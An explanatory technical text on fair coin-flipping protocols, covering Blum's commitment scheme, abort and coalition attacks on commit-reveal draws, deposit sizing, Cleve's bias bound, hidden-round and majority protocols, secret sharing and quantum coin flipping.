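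Blum's own version uses squares instead of hashes. Bob multiplies two large primes, each of which leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4, and sends Alice the product $n$. Alice picks a number $x$ and sends the remainder of $x^2$ when divided by $n$. With the toy value $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$, she might pick 2 and send 4. The only other numbers below 77 whose squares leave remainder 4 are 9, 68 and 75. A quantity called the Jacobi symbol, which anyone can compute quickly without knowing the primes, is −1 for 2 and 75 and +1 for 9 and 68. Bob guesses the symbol of Alice's number, and she then reveals the number.

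Bob can only guess, however much computing power he has, because the 4 could have come from either pair. Alice could cheat only by finding a number from the other pair, and this would give her the primes (the difference between 9 and 2 is 7, which is one of them). Blum therefore had Bob use a 160-digit $n$, and did not expect its primes to stay secret for more than five years.

No commitment is secure if both Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. Either of them could list every possible way to open a given commitment. If the list includes openings for both bits, Alice can change her bit after committing. If it includes openings for only one, Bob can learn her bit before she reveals it.

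### Changing, guessing or copying a commitment

If Alice could open the same $c$ as either 0 or 1, she would wait for $b$, open $c$ to match it, and win every time. A good hash function prevents this. Bob's best attack is to try every possible $r$, which works if $r$ is too short. With a 20-bit $r$, he can find $a$ by computing about two million hashes, which takes an ordinary computer seconds at most.

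Copying becomes possible when more than one participant commits. Suppose Alice and Bob both commit to bits before either opens. Bob waits for Alice's commitment $c$ and sends it back as his own. When she reveals $a$ and $r$, he reveals them too. His opening passes the check, and the two bits always match, although he knew nothing about $a$ when he committed. This can't happen in Blum's protocol because Bob sends his bit openly instead of committing to it. If three participants XOR their bits, Carol can cancel Alice's bit by copying her commitment. The result is then Bob's bit, so Bob and Carol can control the coin if they work together.

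Participants can prevent exact copying by including their names and the run number in the hash. A copied commitment then opens to somebody else's name, and the others reject it. *Verifiable Randomness for Blockchain-Based Lottery Systems* (Ferreira, Zúquete and Bartolomeu, 2026) does this with each player's address on a blockchain, a public record that many computers maintain together, adding entries one block at a time.

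With some kinds of commitment, Bob can cheat even if exact copies are rejected. A Pedersen commitment to a number $m$ has the form $g^m h^r$, where $g$ and $h$ are public. Bob can multiply Alice's commitment by $g$ to get a commitment to $m+1$ with the same $r$, without knowing $m$ or $r$. Once she opens hers, he can open his. If the coin depends on whether the sum of their numbers is odd or even, Bob has fixed the result, because the sum is $2m+1$, which is odd. Chung and colleagues therefore use non-malleable commitments, which nobody can turn into commitments to related values.

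### Quitting after seeing the result

After Bob's message, Alice knows both bits and Bob knows only his own. If she has lost, she can simply stop. As Moran, Naor and Segev point out in *An Optimally Fair Coin Toss*, Blum's protocol guarantees Bob an unbiased coin only if Alice doesn't quit early. How much she gains depends on what happens after an abort:

| What follows when Alice aborts | Her chance of winning |
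|---|---|
| She loses | 1/2 |
| Bob tosses a coin of his own | 3/4 |
| One fresh flip, which she must finish | 3/4 |
| Up to two fresh flips | 7/8 |
| As many fresh flips as she likes | approaches 1 |

She wins the first flip half the time. When she loses, she quits and gets a fresh flip, which she also wins half the time, so her total chance of winning is ½ + ½·½ = ¾. With up to $m$ fresh flips, her chance is $1 - 2^{-(m+1)}$.

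In the first section's example, two agents drew a lottery for a machine instead of fighting over it. If they go back to fighting whenever one of them aborts, agent A can abort each time it would lose the lottery. It wins with probability 0.6 and otherwise fights, which is worth 0.48 to it, so it expects 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.792 in total. Agent B expects only 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.128, less than the 0.32 it would expect from fighting at the start. If B foresees this, it will refuse the lottery.

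CodeHawks' *Rock Paper Scissors* (2025), an audit finding, describes the same flaw in the working code of a game run by a smart contract, a program that a blockchain's computers execute. Both players commit to a move and then reveal it. The player who reveals second can see the first player's move and let the time limit pass instead of revealing a losing move. The auditor expected most games to finish only when the result suited the player who revealed second.

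If an abort counts as a loss, Alice gains nothing by quitting a flip she has lost. She can still bias the coin, but only against herself, by quitting a flip she would have won. Chung and colleagues identify this as the fairness Blum originally aimed for. It suits two participants who care only about winning. If other agents also act on the result, Alice can bias it for them by losing deliberately. With three or more participants, one may also quit to help an accomplice win.

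The rule also gives Bob a new way to cheat. If he can block Alice's connection after she commits, he wins without knowing her bit or the result. Moran and colleagues mention an attacker who controls the channel as one reason to want a protocol that gives the honest party a fair bit even after an abort. No two-party protocol can do this perfectly.

### When a coalition holds the last reveals

Larger groups often leave out a missing value and combine the rest, so that one absent participant can't block the draw. Suppose the coin is the XOR of everyone's bits. A cheater can commit to 1 and wait until all the others have opened their bits. It can then open its own bit to flip the result or withhold it to leave the result unchanged. This gives the cheater full control of the coin, which is worse than a fresh flip, where Alice gets the result she wants with probability ¾.

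Taking one bit of a hash of all the revealed values weakens a lone cheater, because revealing and withholding may give the same bit. But a coalition that holds the last $k$ reveals can open any subset of them, so it can choose among as many as $2^k$ results. Reynouard (2025) gives this count in *Pseudo-MDPs* for Ethereum, a blockchain that uses a version of commit-reveal.

In a simple model, each subset gives an independent fair bit. The coalition then fails only if all $2^k$ bits are unfavourable, so its chance of getting the bit it wants is

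$$1 - 2^{-2^k}.$$

If it instead wants a result that an honest draw would produce with probability $p$, its chance is $1 - (1-p)^{2^k}$.

| Last reveals held | Results to choose from | Chance of a wanted bit | Chance of a 1-in-10 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 2 | 75% | 19% |
| 2 | 4 | 93.75% | 34% |
| 3 | 8 | 99.6% | 57% |
| 4 | 16 | 99.998% | 81% |

This problem affects the design in *Eating Sandwiches* (Alpos, Amores-Sesar and colleagues, 2023), where recent block makers jointly draw a random order for the transactions in a block. The random order is meant to stop "sandwich" attacks, in which a trader buys just before somebody else's purchase and sells just after it. A random order puts the three transactions in the attacker's preferred sequence one time in six. In the simple model, a coalition that controls the last three reveals gets that sequence 77% of the time.

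One remedy is to cut every transaction into many chunks and shuffle all of them. The attack is then profitable only if most of the chunks land in the right order, which happens in few shuffles.

Other draws can use the same idea if the prize is divisible. Suppose two agents split a machine's week into 100 equal slots and use 100 bits of one hash to assign them. Without cheating, each expects 50 slots, with a standard deviation of 5. An agent that holds the last reveal picks the better of two allocations, which gives it about 53 slots on average. With eight allocations to choose from, it gets about 57. If one bit decided the whole week, the agent would expect 75% of it when choosing between two outcomes and 99.6% when choosing among eight. Splitting doesn't help when the machine can run only one job.

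### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit can make quitting too expensive. Suppose Alice wins a prize worth $V$ if the flip goes her way, and forfeits a deposit $D$ if she aborts. An abort leads to a fresh flip. Once she has lost, opening her commitment gets her no prize but returns her deposit. Quitting buys a half chance at the prize, so she gains $V/2 - D$ on average. The deposit must therefore satisfy

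$$D \ge \frac{V}{2}.$$

This holds even with unlimited reruns if she has to put down a new deposit each time, because each rerun costs her another $D$ for a half chance of winning. With a smaller deposit, she would keep quitting until she won. After a lost flip, she would forfeit two deposits on average before winning, for an average gain of $V - 2D$. With a prize of 100 and a deposit of 40, she would gain 20 on average.

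A deposit of half the prize is enough only because Alice can't predict the fresh flip. If the protocol instead leaves out missing values, the last participant to reveal can compute both possible results before choosing whether to reveal. When revealing would lose and withholding would win, withholding is worth the full $V$, so the deposit must be at least $V$. This also deters a coalition if $V$ is the prize's total value to its members, since they must forfeit at least one deposit to change the result. But it locks up a lot of money, since ten agents competing for a prize of 100 would need to deposit 1,000 in total.

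In *Ledger-State Stigmergy*, Paredes García (2026) studies software agents that coordinate by reading and writing a shared blockchain. He considers the main risk of commit-reveal to be that an agent commits and then doesn't reveal, and notes that deposits add friction. Instead of collecting a deposit, Alpos and colleagues hold back the payment that block makers already earn, and destroy it if the block makers don't open their commitments. They acknowledge that an attack can be worth more than the payment.

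The larger difficulty is that nobody else knows what the result is worth to Alice. Shang and Chen (2026), in *Economic Security of VDF-Based Randomness Beacons*, count side bets and financial contracts on the outcome as part of a cheater's reward. Suppose the prize is 100 and the deposit is 50, which is just enough to make quitting unprofitable. Alice then makes a private bet that pays 60 if she wins. If she quits a lost flip, she forfeits the deposit but gets a half chance at 160, so she gains 80 − 50 = 30 on average. In general, a side bet that pays $S$ raises the required deposit to $(V+S)/2$. She can place the bet after everyone has agreed on the deposit, and a bribe from anyone who cares about the result has the same effect.

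Bets also undermine the rule that an abort counts as a loss. If Alice has a bet that pays 150 when Bob wins, she will abort once she sees that she has won the prize of 100. The deposit would have to be at least 50, the difference between the two payoffs, to stop her.

In Shang and Chen's model, the reward varies over time and the cheater sees it before deciding whether to attack, so a deposit based on the average reward is too small when the reward is high. Suppose the reward is 10 in most rounds but 1,000 in one round out of a hundred, averaging about 20. If the coin is flipped again after an abort, a deposit of 10, half the average reward, is twice what an ordinary round needs, but the valuable round needs 500.

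### Drawing the order of reveals at random

A cheater can also lose its advantage if it can't choose to reveal last. *Commit-Reveal$^2$* (2025) describes a protocol with two layers of commitment. Each participant hashes its secret, hashes the result again, and publishes only the second hash. Once all the second hashes are public, the participants reveal the first ones. The first hashes determine a random order in which the participants then reveal their secrets. The final value comes from the secrets, which nobody could work out from the hashes.

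Someone still has to reveal last, but a lone cheater among ten participants is last only a tenth of the time. If the protocol left out a withheld value, the cheater would get the bit it wants 0.1 × 0.75 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 52.5% of the time, compared with 75% when it can always reveal last.

Larger coalitions keep more of their power. If five of the ten cheat together, half the time one of them is last, and 2/9 of the time two of them hold the last two places. In the same model, they get the bit they want about 67% of the time. That is still a large bias, though far less than the near certainty they would have if all five could wait for the others.

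The participants also draw the order by committing and revealing, so someone moves last in this step too. If that participant belongs to the coalition, it could see that the order is bad for its partners and withhold its first hash. If the others then draw a new order, the coalition gets a second try. *Commit-Reveal$^2$* makes this expensive by taking the deposits of participants who don't cooperate. A fixed order also makes it obvious whose message is missing.

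The participants exchange most messages outside the blockchain, and a leader coordinates them. If the leader or anybody else stalls, the group can continue through a smart contract, which also settles disputes. For small and medium-sized groups, this reduced blockchain fees by more than 80% compared with doing everything on the blockchain.

### Adding a block hash that nobody knows yet

The lottery by Ferreira and colleagues needs no deposits, because nobody has to reveal anything. Each player pays for a ticket and commits to a secret value. After sales close, the lottery's creator names a future block as the deadline for revealing. The contract then combines three things:

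- the XOR of all the players' entries, using the revealed value for those who opened and the commitment itself for those who didn't
- the hash of the deadline block
- the number of players who revealed

It hashes these together, divides the result by the number of players, and uses the remainder to pick the winner.

A player who waits for everyone else can still choose between two entries, its revealed value and its commitment. But the deadline block doesn't exist yet, so the player can't tell which entry would win and gains nothing by withholding. The lottery also finishes no matter how many players stay silent.

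Ferreira and colleagues also argue that players can't know in advance who will reveal last. This is a weaker defence, since reveals are public and a player can wait and count how many are missing. They suggest accepting only a limited number of reveals, so that players who wait risk being left out. They leave finding the best limit to future work.

Whoever produces the deadline block now moves last, after every other input is public. The producer can reorder the block's transactions, compute the winner for each ordering, and publish the ordering it likes best. If it holds one of five tickets and tries ten orderings, it wins with probability $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. It can also leave other players' reveals out of the block.

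Ferreira and colleagues acknowledge that a block producer might influence the draw and suggest using the hashes of several consecutive blocks. But the producer of the final block knows the earlier hashes and can still try many versions of its own block. The researchers also ran 10,000 test lotteries with five players and found that each player won about equally often. No one attacked those lotteries, so they provide little evidence of how the design would cope with a dishonest block producer.

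The creator also has some power over the result. On a blockchain that announces its block producers in advance, a creator who also produces blocks could name one of its own blocks as the deadline. The creator must also call the function that announces the winner within 255 blocks of the deadline, because the contract can't look up older hashes. Anyone can work out the winner as soon as the deadline block is public, so a creator who dislikes the result can let the 255 blocks pass without calling the function. If the players then hold a new lottery, the creator gets another draw. Letting any player call the function would prevent this.

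### Cheating or a broken connection?

Penalties for aborting work only if the participants agree on who aborted. Alice may refuse to open her commitment and claim that Bob's bit never arrived. Bob may receive her opening, see that he has lost, and claim that she never sent it.

Blum's answer was to have both sides sign their messages and take disputes to a judge, whose rules are mechanical enough for a computer to apply. The judge demands all the signed messages and checks that they are consistent. If either side can show a signed message from the other's part in the flip, the judge orders them to finish it, which deals with both excuses. Blum noticed that Bob might ignore Alice's commitment and claim much later that he had answered it and she had dropped a flip she was losing. To guard against this, Alice needs a signed letter that ends the exchange.

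On a blockchain, a smart contract can perform many of the judge's tasks. Participants post their messages publicly, so everyone can see which ones are missing at the deadline. Chung and colleagues model this by assuming that when a participant aborts, all honest participants notice in the next round. But a contract can't make an agent reveal a secret that only the agent knows. It can only penalise the agent, unless the commitment is a special kind that others can force open with a long computation.

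A missing message also doesn't show why it is missing. Reynouard notes that a cheater can pass off withholding as a network problem. a16z crypto's *‘Accountable liveness’* introduces research on the related question of when a blockchain can identify and punish computers that stall it. In a single coin flip, any penalty for silence will sometimes hit honest agents. If each honest message has a 1% chance of missing the deadline, a draw among 50 honest agents will be missing at least one message about 40% of the time, and each agent will lose 1% of its deposit per draw on average.

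A longer deadline reduces these accidents, but it also gives the last mover more time to place bets on a result that only it knows. Participants should agree on the deadline before anyone commits, because whoever sets it later can choose a time when a rival is offline. Even then, block producers on a blockchain decide whose message gets in on time.

Over many flips, an agent that cheats builds up a different record from one with a bad connection. A bad connection interrupts wins and losses equally often, but an agent that quits whenever it is losing will win every flip it finishes. An honest agent would win ten finished flips in a row only about one time in a thousand. A careful cheater can hide by quitting only some of the flips it is losing, and one with a bad record can return under a new name if new identities are easy to create.

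## How fair can a coin be when a party may quit?

A penalty for silence will sometimes punish an agent whose connection has failed, so agents may prefer a protocol that leaves the honest side with a fair coin even if the other side stops responding. Cleve (1986), in *Limits on the Security of Coin Flips*, proved that no two-party protocol can guarantee this, because one party can always bias the other's coin by quitting at the right moment. The bias can be small if the parties exchange many messages, and researchers have since worked out fairly precisely how small.

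### Cleve's theorem

In Cleve's model, Alice and Bob each have a private supply of random bits and exchange messages for $r$ rounds. In each round Alice sends a message and Bob replies. At the end each outputs a bit, and an honest party must output one even if the other quits halfway. The two outputs don't have to agree every time. Cleve requires only that they match with probability at least $\tfrac12 + \gamma$ when both parties are honest, for some positive $\gamma$. Then at least one party has a way of cheating that biases the other's output by at least

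$$\frac{\gamma}{4r+1}.$$

If honest parties always agree, $\gamma$ is ½ and the bound becomes $1/(8r+2)$. That is 0.0122 for 10 rounds, 0.00125 for 100 and 0.000125 for 1,000.

No cryptographic assumption avoids this because, as Moran and colleagues point out, the cheater only has to run the honest program and decide when to stop, which takes hardly more computing power than being honest. A protocol with enough rounds to make the bias negligible would be impractical. The theorem therefore rules out strong fairness between two parties, where strong fairness means that no cheater can noticeably bias the outcome in any direction.

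The proof tracks each party's backup bit, the bit it would output if the other quit now. Let $b_0$ and $a_1$ be Bob's and Alice's backup bits before anyone has sent a message. Alice's message in round $i$ changes Bob's backup bit from $b_{i-1}$ to $b_i$, and Bob's reply changes hers from $a_i$ to $a_{i+1}$. The last two, $b_r$ and $a_{r+1}$, are what they output when nobody quits. The backup bits are independent at first, so if they are fair coins they match half the time, but by the end they match with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. Some message must therefore raise the chance of a match, and whoever sends it can cheat.

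Suppose Alice wants Bob to output 1. Before sending her message in round $i$, she looks at her own backup bit $a_i$ and treats it as a forecast. If it is 1, she sends the message and then quits, which leaves Bob with $b_i$. If it is 0, she quits at once, which leaves him with $b_{i-1}$. Her bias towards 1 is

$$\Pr[a_i = 1,\, b_i = 1] + \Pr[a_i = 0,\, b_{i-1} = 1] - \tfrac12.$$

If she wants a 0, she swaps the two cases. The biases of these two cheats add up to

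$$\Pr[a_i = b_i] - \Pr[a_i = b_{i-1}],$$

which is exactly how much her message raises the chance of a match. The same calculation works for Bob's messages. There are $2r$ messages with two cheats each, so if the first backup bits are fair, these $4r$ cheats gain at least $\gamma$ between them. Cleve adds one more cheat, in which Alice quits at the very start, to cover the case where Bob's first backup bit is not fair. The $4r+1$ cheats then always gain at least $\gamma$ in total, so the best of them gains at least $\gamma/(4r+1)$.

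Blum's telephone toss fits into two rounds if Bob's last message is empty. Suppose that if one party quits before the other knows the result, the remaining party tosses its own coin.

| Moment | Alice's backup | Bob's backup | Chance that they match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any message | Her own coin | His own coin | 1/2 |
| After Alice commits | Her own coin | His own coin | 1/2 |
| After Bob announces his bit | The result | His own coin | 1/2 |
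| After Alice opens her commitment | The result | The result | 1 |

All of the ½ rise comes from Alice's last message. She can cheat in two ways at that point, and the rise is split equally between them, so each gives a bias of ¼. That is why she could win three times out of four when Bob responded to an abort by tossing his own coin. Cleve's bound for two rounds is only 1/18, or about 0.056. To get closer to that bound, a protocol has to spread the rise over many messages.

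### Taking the majority of many flips

One way to do this is to flip many coins and let the majority decide. Cleve describes a version for an odd number of rounds $r$ and traces the idea to an unpublished manuscript by Awerbuch, Blum and others. Bob first commits to $r$ random bits. In each round, Alice sends a random bit and Bob then opens his next commitment. The XOR of the two bits is that round's flip, and the final result is the bit that comes up in most rounds. If Bob stops opening commitments, Alice does the current flip and all the remaining ones herself.

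Alice can't gain much, because she must send each bit before she sees Bob's. Bob knows each flip before he opens it, so he can quit at the first one that goes against him. Alice then redoes that flip, and half the time it goes in his favor. But a single flip decides the majority only if the others are evenly split. With 101 flips, the other 100 split evenly about 8% of the time, so Bob raises his chance of winning by about 4 percentage points.

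Khorasgani, Maji and Mukherjee (2019), in *Estimating Gaps in Martingales and Applications to Coin-Tossing*, study an adversary who may restart one participant after seeing its message, which has the same effect as Bob's abort. They put the bias of an $n$-flip majority at $1/\sqrt{2\pi n}$, so reducing the bias to 1% takes 1,592 flips. They also construct a better rule that needs only 625, although its bias still shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

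The majority protocol's weakness is its public score, which lets Bob see how much each flip matters before he decides whether to open it.

### Hiding the round that matters

Moran, Naor and Segev reduced the bias to order $1/r$ by hiding the round in which the parties learn the result. Their protocol is easiest to understand with a trusted dealer, whom the parties later replace.

1. The dealer secretly picks a special round $i^*$, each of the $r$ rounds being equally likely, and a fair coin $c$.
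2. In every round before $i^*$, Alice and Bob each get a fresh random bit, independent of the other's.
3. From round $i^*$ onwards, both get $c$ every time.
4. If one of them quits, the other outputs the last bit it received. If nobody quits, both output $c$.

Suppose Alice gets her bit first in every round, and in a five-round run the special round is the third:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
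| Alice's bit | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bob's bit | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If Alice quits in round 2 after seeing her bit, Bob outputs his bit from round 1, which is independent of everything she has seen. If she quits in round 4, he already has the result. She can bias the outcome only by quitting in round 3, when she has the result and Bob still has his old random bit, 0. But as far as she can tell, the special round could be the second, third, fourth or fifth. Her bit is a fair coin in every round, so she has at most a $1/r$ chance of quitting in the right one. Even then, Bob's old bit equals the result half the time, so her bias is at most $1/(2r)$.

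A cheater who wants Bob to output 1 can quit on first seeing a 0, and Moran and colleagues calculate that this gives a bias of $(1-2^{-r})/(2r)$. With two rounds that is 3/16, compared with 1/4 for Blum's protocol. They then halve the bias by having Alice and Bob take turns learning their bit first, so that Alice has the advantage only if she goes first in the special round. This brings the bias to at most $1/(4r-c)$ for some constant $c$, about twice Cleve's lower bound. A known attack on this protocol achieves essentially $1/(4r)$, so closing the gap would require a better protocol or a stronger lower bound than Cleve's.

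To do without the dealer, the parties run a joint computation that splits each bit into two shares. One share is a random bit and the other is its XOR with the real bit, so neither share alone reveals anything about the real bit. Each party holds one share of each bit, and in each round they exchange the shares for that round. Authentication tags let each party detect a false share. If a party quits during this set-up, it has seen only random-looking shares, and the other party tosses a coin by itself. The set-up relies on oblivious transfer, a protocol in which a receiver learns one of a sender's two messages and the sender doesn't find out which.

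| Rounds | Cleve's lower bound | Majority of flips (approximate) | Hidden round (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0122 | 0.126 | 0.025 |
| 100 | 0.00125 | 0.040 | 0.0025 |
| 1,000 | 0.000125 | 0.013 | 0.00025 |

Hiding the special round makes a profitable abort rare, but no less profitable when it happens. If Alice's bit changes from 1 to 0 in the final round, she knows that this was the special round and that Bob still holds a random bit. If she wins a prize worth $V$ when he outputs 1, quitting at that point is worth $V/2$ to her. So a deposit meant to deter every abort still has to be half the prize, as in an ordinary flip that the parties repeat after an abort.

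The same method can give each party private advice. Moran and colleagues show that two parties can draw from any joint distribution that a computer can sample efficiently, with each learning only its own part. The error after $r$ rounds, ignoring a constant number of set-up rounds, is at most $d/(2r)$, where $d$ measures how far the joint distribution is from two independent draws. For a common coin, $d$ is ½. In the game of Chicken, the best advice puts ⅓ on each of three outcomes and never has both players dare. Its $d$ is 2/9, so 100 rounds would bring the players within about 0.0011 of a trusted mediator.

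### Cheaters with unlimited computing power

The majority protocol needs only commitments, while the hidden-round protocol needs oblivious transfer. In 1993, Cleve and Impagliazzo found a reason for this difference when they proved that every $r$-round two-party protocol has a bias of order at least $1/\sqrt r$ against a cheater who has unlimited computing power but can cheat only by quitting early.

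Cleve and Impagliazzo track $X_i$, the probability that the result will be 1 given the first $i$ messages. It starts at ½ and ends at 0 or 1. Each message leaves it unchanged on average, because nobody can predict which way new information will move it, so the expected squares of the changes add up to the variance of the final value, which is ¼. With $r$ messages, the average squared change is $1/(4r)$, which corresponds to a change of about $1/(2\sqrt r)$. They proved that, with probability at least 1/5, some message changes $X_i$ by at least $1/(32\sqrt r)$.

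*Tighter Bounds on Multi-Party Coin Flipping* (Beimel, Haitner and colleagues, 2021) explains that the sender of the message that causes the jump can exploit it. The sender can compute the new value of $X_i$ before sending the message, but the receiver's backup bit can't reflect the message until it arrives. A sender that wants a 0 therefore quits if its message would raise the probability of a 1. Making the backup bits independent of the course of the protocol wouldn't solve the problem, because a cheater could then quit whenever the backup was more favourable than carrying on.

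In the hidden-round protocol, an ordinary cheater can't compute $X_i$ because the set-up messages conceal the special round, but a cheater with unlimited computing power could. Khorasgani and colleagues give an explicit lower bound on the bias such a cheater can achieve when the parties have ideal commitments. For a fair coin, the bound is about $0.03/\sqrt{r+1}$, or 0.0029 for 100 rounds, which is more than twice Cleve's figure.

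The limit also matters for agents with ordinary computers. Ideal commitments exist trivially in this model because a cheater that can only quit can't change a value it has committed to, so the bound covers every protocol that uses commitments without relying on how they are built. Haitner, Makriyannis and Omri (2021), in *On the Complexity of Fair Coin Flipping*, report that Maji and Wang extended the bound to protocols built on an ideal hash function. For protocols with a fixed number of rounds, Haitner and colleagues prove that beating $1/\sqrt r$ by a large enough constant factor would also give two strangers a way to agree on a secret while others listen. (Their method guarantees secrecy only for infinitely many key lengths, not all of them.) Agents that have only a hash function should therefore expect a bias of order $1/\sqrt r$, and they probably need public-key cryptography to do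 better.

### Three or more agents

Cleve extended the theorem to groups by dividing the participants into two halves and treating each half as a single party. If all the members of one half collude, they can cheat in the same way as a single party in the two-party theorem. When $s$ participants take turns sending messages over $k$ channels for $r$ rounds, one half can bias an honest participant's output by at least $\gamma/(4rsk+1)$. For ten agents that always agree, share one channel and run 100 rounds, the bound is about 0.000125.

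Majority voting still works in a group, but each cheater can quit once and force a new toss, so the bias grows with the number of cheaters. If all but one of $t$ agents are dishonest, the bias is of order $t/\sqrt r$. The method of hiding a special round is harder to extend to groups, but *Protocols for Multiparty Coin Toss With Dishonest Majority*, by Beimel, Omri and Orlov, does so for cases where fewer than two thirds of the participants cheat. The bias is then of order $1/r$ for a fixed number of participants.

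Haitner and Tsfadia (2021), in *An Almost-Optimally Fair Three-Party Coin-Flipping Protocol*, explain how two cheaters among three agents can detect the special round before the honest agent has its result. If one agent quits, the other two have to toss a coin between themselves, and since one of them may also quit, this second toss needs its own backup bits. Once the special round has arrived and the result is 1, all these inner backup bits must be 1, or the cheaters could quit one after the other and leave the honest agent with a 0. Before the special round, the inner backups must be a mixture of 0s and 1s, because the second toss has to be fair. But the two cheaters can open the backups they would use together if the honest agent quit. They look at these at the start of each round, and if all the bits are the same, they know that the special round has come.

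Haitner and Tsfadia avoid the sudden jump by going back to a majority of flips and improving the backup bits. It is easiest to see how with two agents. Let $\delta$ be the chance that 1 wins the majority once the next flip is known. Before revealing that flip, the protocol gives each agent a backup bit that is 1 with probability $\delta$. An agent that quits after seeing the flip gains nothing, since the other's backup already has the right odds. The backup bit does leak a little about the flip, so an agent may prefer to quit after seeing its own backup. But the leak is small. If the first flip moves the chance of a 1 from ½ to $\tfrac12 \pm \Delta$, an agent whose backup is 1 can infer that the chance is now

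$$\left(\tfrac12+\Delta\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac12-\Delta\right)^2 = \tfrac12 + 2\Delta^2.$$

In a majority of 101 flips, $\Delta$ is about 0.04 and $2\Delta^2$ is about 0.003. The protocol also gives more weight to early rounds, because a late flip can otherwise change the odds a lot when the score is close.

With three agents, this approach gives a bias of order $(\log r)^3/r$. Buchbinder, Haitner and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Coin Flipping*, reduced this to $\sqrt{\log r}/r$ and extended the method to larger groups by adding random noise to the backup odds. Ignoring logarithms, their bias shrinks like $r^{-2/3}$ for four agents and $r^{-4/7}$ for five, so the advantage over a plain majority shrinks quickly as agents are added. These bounds describe what happens as $r$ grows without limit, and the theorem assumes at most $\tfrac12\log\log r$ agents. For four agents, that requires at least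 $2^{256}$ rounds if the logarithms are in base 2.

For larger groups, there may be little room for improvement. Beimel, Haitner and colleagues prove that if the number of agents is at least some fixed positive power of $r$, however small, a coalition of all but one can bias the coin by $1/\sqrt r$, up to logarithmic factors. Their attack runs on an ordinary computer, so oblivious transfer doesn't help.

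Cohen, Haitner and colleagues (2021), in *From Fairness to Full Security in Multiparty Computation*, found a way to stop the bias from growing with the number of cheaters. The agents choose a small random committee, and only its members toss the coin. If at least a fixed share of the agents are honest, even 1%, the committee will very probably include some honest members. The bias is then of order $1/\sqrt r$ once $r$ is well above the committee's size.

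### When most participants are honest

If more than half of the participants are honest, quitting no longer helps a cheater, because the honest participants can finish the draw alone. They use secret sharing, which splits a value into pieces so that a set number of pieces reveals it but any fewer reveal nothing about it.

Suppose five agents want any three of them to be able to recover a number between 0 and 10. To share the number 7, a dealer picks two random coefficients, say 3 and 2, and forms the polynomial $f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x^2$, keeping only the remainder after division by 11. Agent 1 gets $f(1) = 1$, and agents 2 to 5 get 10, 1, 7 and 6. Any three shares determine the polynomial. From the first three, for example, the secret is

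$$f(0) = 3f(1) - 3f(2) + f(3) = 3 - 30 + 1 = -26,$$

which leaves remainder 7. Two shares reveal nothing, because for every possible secret there is exactly one polynomial of this kind that passes through both points.

To draw a common random number, the agents can proceed like this:

1. Each agent picks a random number from 0 to 10 and privately sends every agent a share of it.
2. The agents check that each dealer's shares fit a single polynomial, without revealing the number, and leave out any dealer that fails.
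3. Each agent adds up the shares it has received from the remaining dealers. The sum of several polynomials is a polynomial too, so this gives the agent a share of the total.
4. The agents publish these summed shares. Any three correct ones reveal the total, and its remainder after division by 11 is the result.

Two cheaters learn nothing about the honest agents' numbers before step 4, since they hold only two shares of each. They can get themselves left out in step 2, but they would have to do so without knowing how it would affect the result. After that, their silence makes no difference, because the three honest agents have enough shares to recover the numbers. The cheaters might still publish false shares, so the agents need a form of secret sharing that lets them detect and discard these.

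Beaver's *Multiparty Protocols Tolerating Half Faulty Processors* shows that participants can compute any function this way, not just a random total, as long as fewer than half of them cheat. Earlier protocols of this kind required that fewer than a third cheat. Beaver's method needs a broadcast channel, which guarantees that everyone receives the same message. Buchbinder and colleagues note that a fair coin toss requires one if a third or more of the participants may cheat.

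Cohen and colleagues describe a general version. The participants run a joint computation that produces shares of the result instead of the result itself. A minority that aborts this computation has too few shares to learn anything. If the protocol also identifies a cheater whenever somebody aborts, the others can exclude that cheater and start again. With at most $t$ cheaters, they therefore need at most $t+1$ attempts.

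To see why none of this helps two agents, suppose that it takes $k$ shares to recover a number and that $m$ of the $n$ agents cheat. The cheaters can read the numbers early if $m \ge k$, and can block the result if $n - m < k$. To prevent both, the agents need

$$m < k \le n - m,$$

which is possible only if $m$ is less than half of $n$. With two agents and one cheater there is no such $k$. If one share is enough, either agent can read the result alone, and if both are needed, either can withhold its share.

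An operator who runs three of the five agents in the example has more control over the result than a party who can only quit. It can wait until the other two agents have dealt their shares, use its own three shares to read their numbers, and then choose its agents' numbers to produce any total it likes. If all the agents had to commit to their numbers first, the operator could only choose whether to withhold. The protocol needs a majority of the participating accounts to be honest, so one operator with many copies can defeat it even if most operators are honest. Secret sharing therefore suits groups in which somebody controls who may join, such as a fixed set of firms with one agent each.

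The shares must also stay private. *Improved Bounds for Coin Flipping, Leader Election, and Random Selection* (2025) studies protocols in which every message is public and cheaters have unlimited computing power. It proves that if each player sends one bit per round and there are few rounds, then as the group grows, an ever smaller fraction of the players can force one outcome almost every time. The constants in the theorem are so large that it applies only to astronomically large groups.

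### Coins made with quantum messages

When two parties have unlimited computing power and can exchange only non-quantum messages, one of them can always force a particular result. *Cheat-Penalised Quantum Weak Coin-Flipping* (Arora, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reviews how far quantum messages can prevent this.

Ambainis, in *A New Protocol and Lower Bounds for Quantum Coin Flipping*, gives a protocol in which a cheater can get a chosen result at most three quarters of the time. Alice picks a bit and sends Bob a particle with three basic states, 0, 1 and 2. The particle is in an equal superposition of states 0 and 1 if her bit is 0, and of states 0 and 2 if her bit is 1. She also picks one of two versions of the superposition at random. Bob replies with a bit. Alice then reveals what she sent, Bob measures the particle to check, and the result is the XOR of the two bits.

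Bob can cheat by measuring the particle as soon as it arrives. Half the time he finds it in state 0, which tells him nothing, so he guesses Alice's bit and is right half the time. Otherwise he finds it in state 1 or 2 and knows her bit. His chance of getting the result he wants is ½ · ½ + ½ = ¾. Alice can cheat by sending some other state and deciding later what to claim about it, but Ambainis proves that her chance is also at most ¾.

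Kitaev showed that no quantum protocol for a strong coin, which has to resist bias in both directions, can improve on this by much. In any such protocol, at least one party can force some result with probability at least $1/\sqrt2$, or about 0.707. A weak coin is for parties who are known to want opposite results, such as Alice and Bob when they toss for the car. It only has to keep each of them from winning too often, so it can allow a party to lose on purpose. In 2007 Mochon proved that quantum protocols can bring the bias of a weak coin arbitrarily close to zero.

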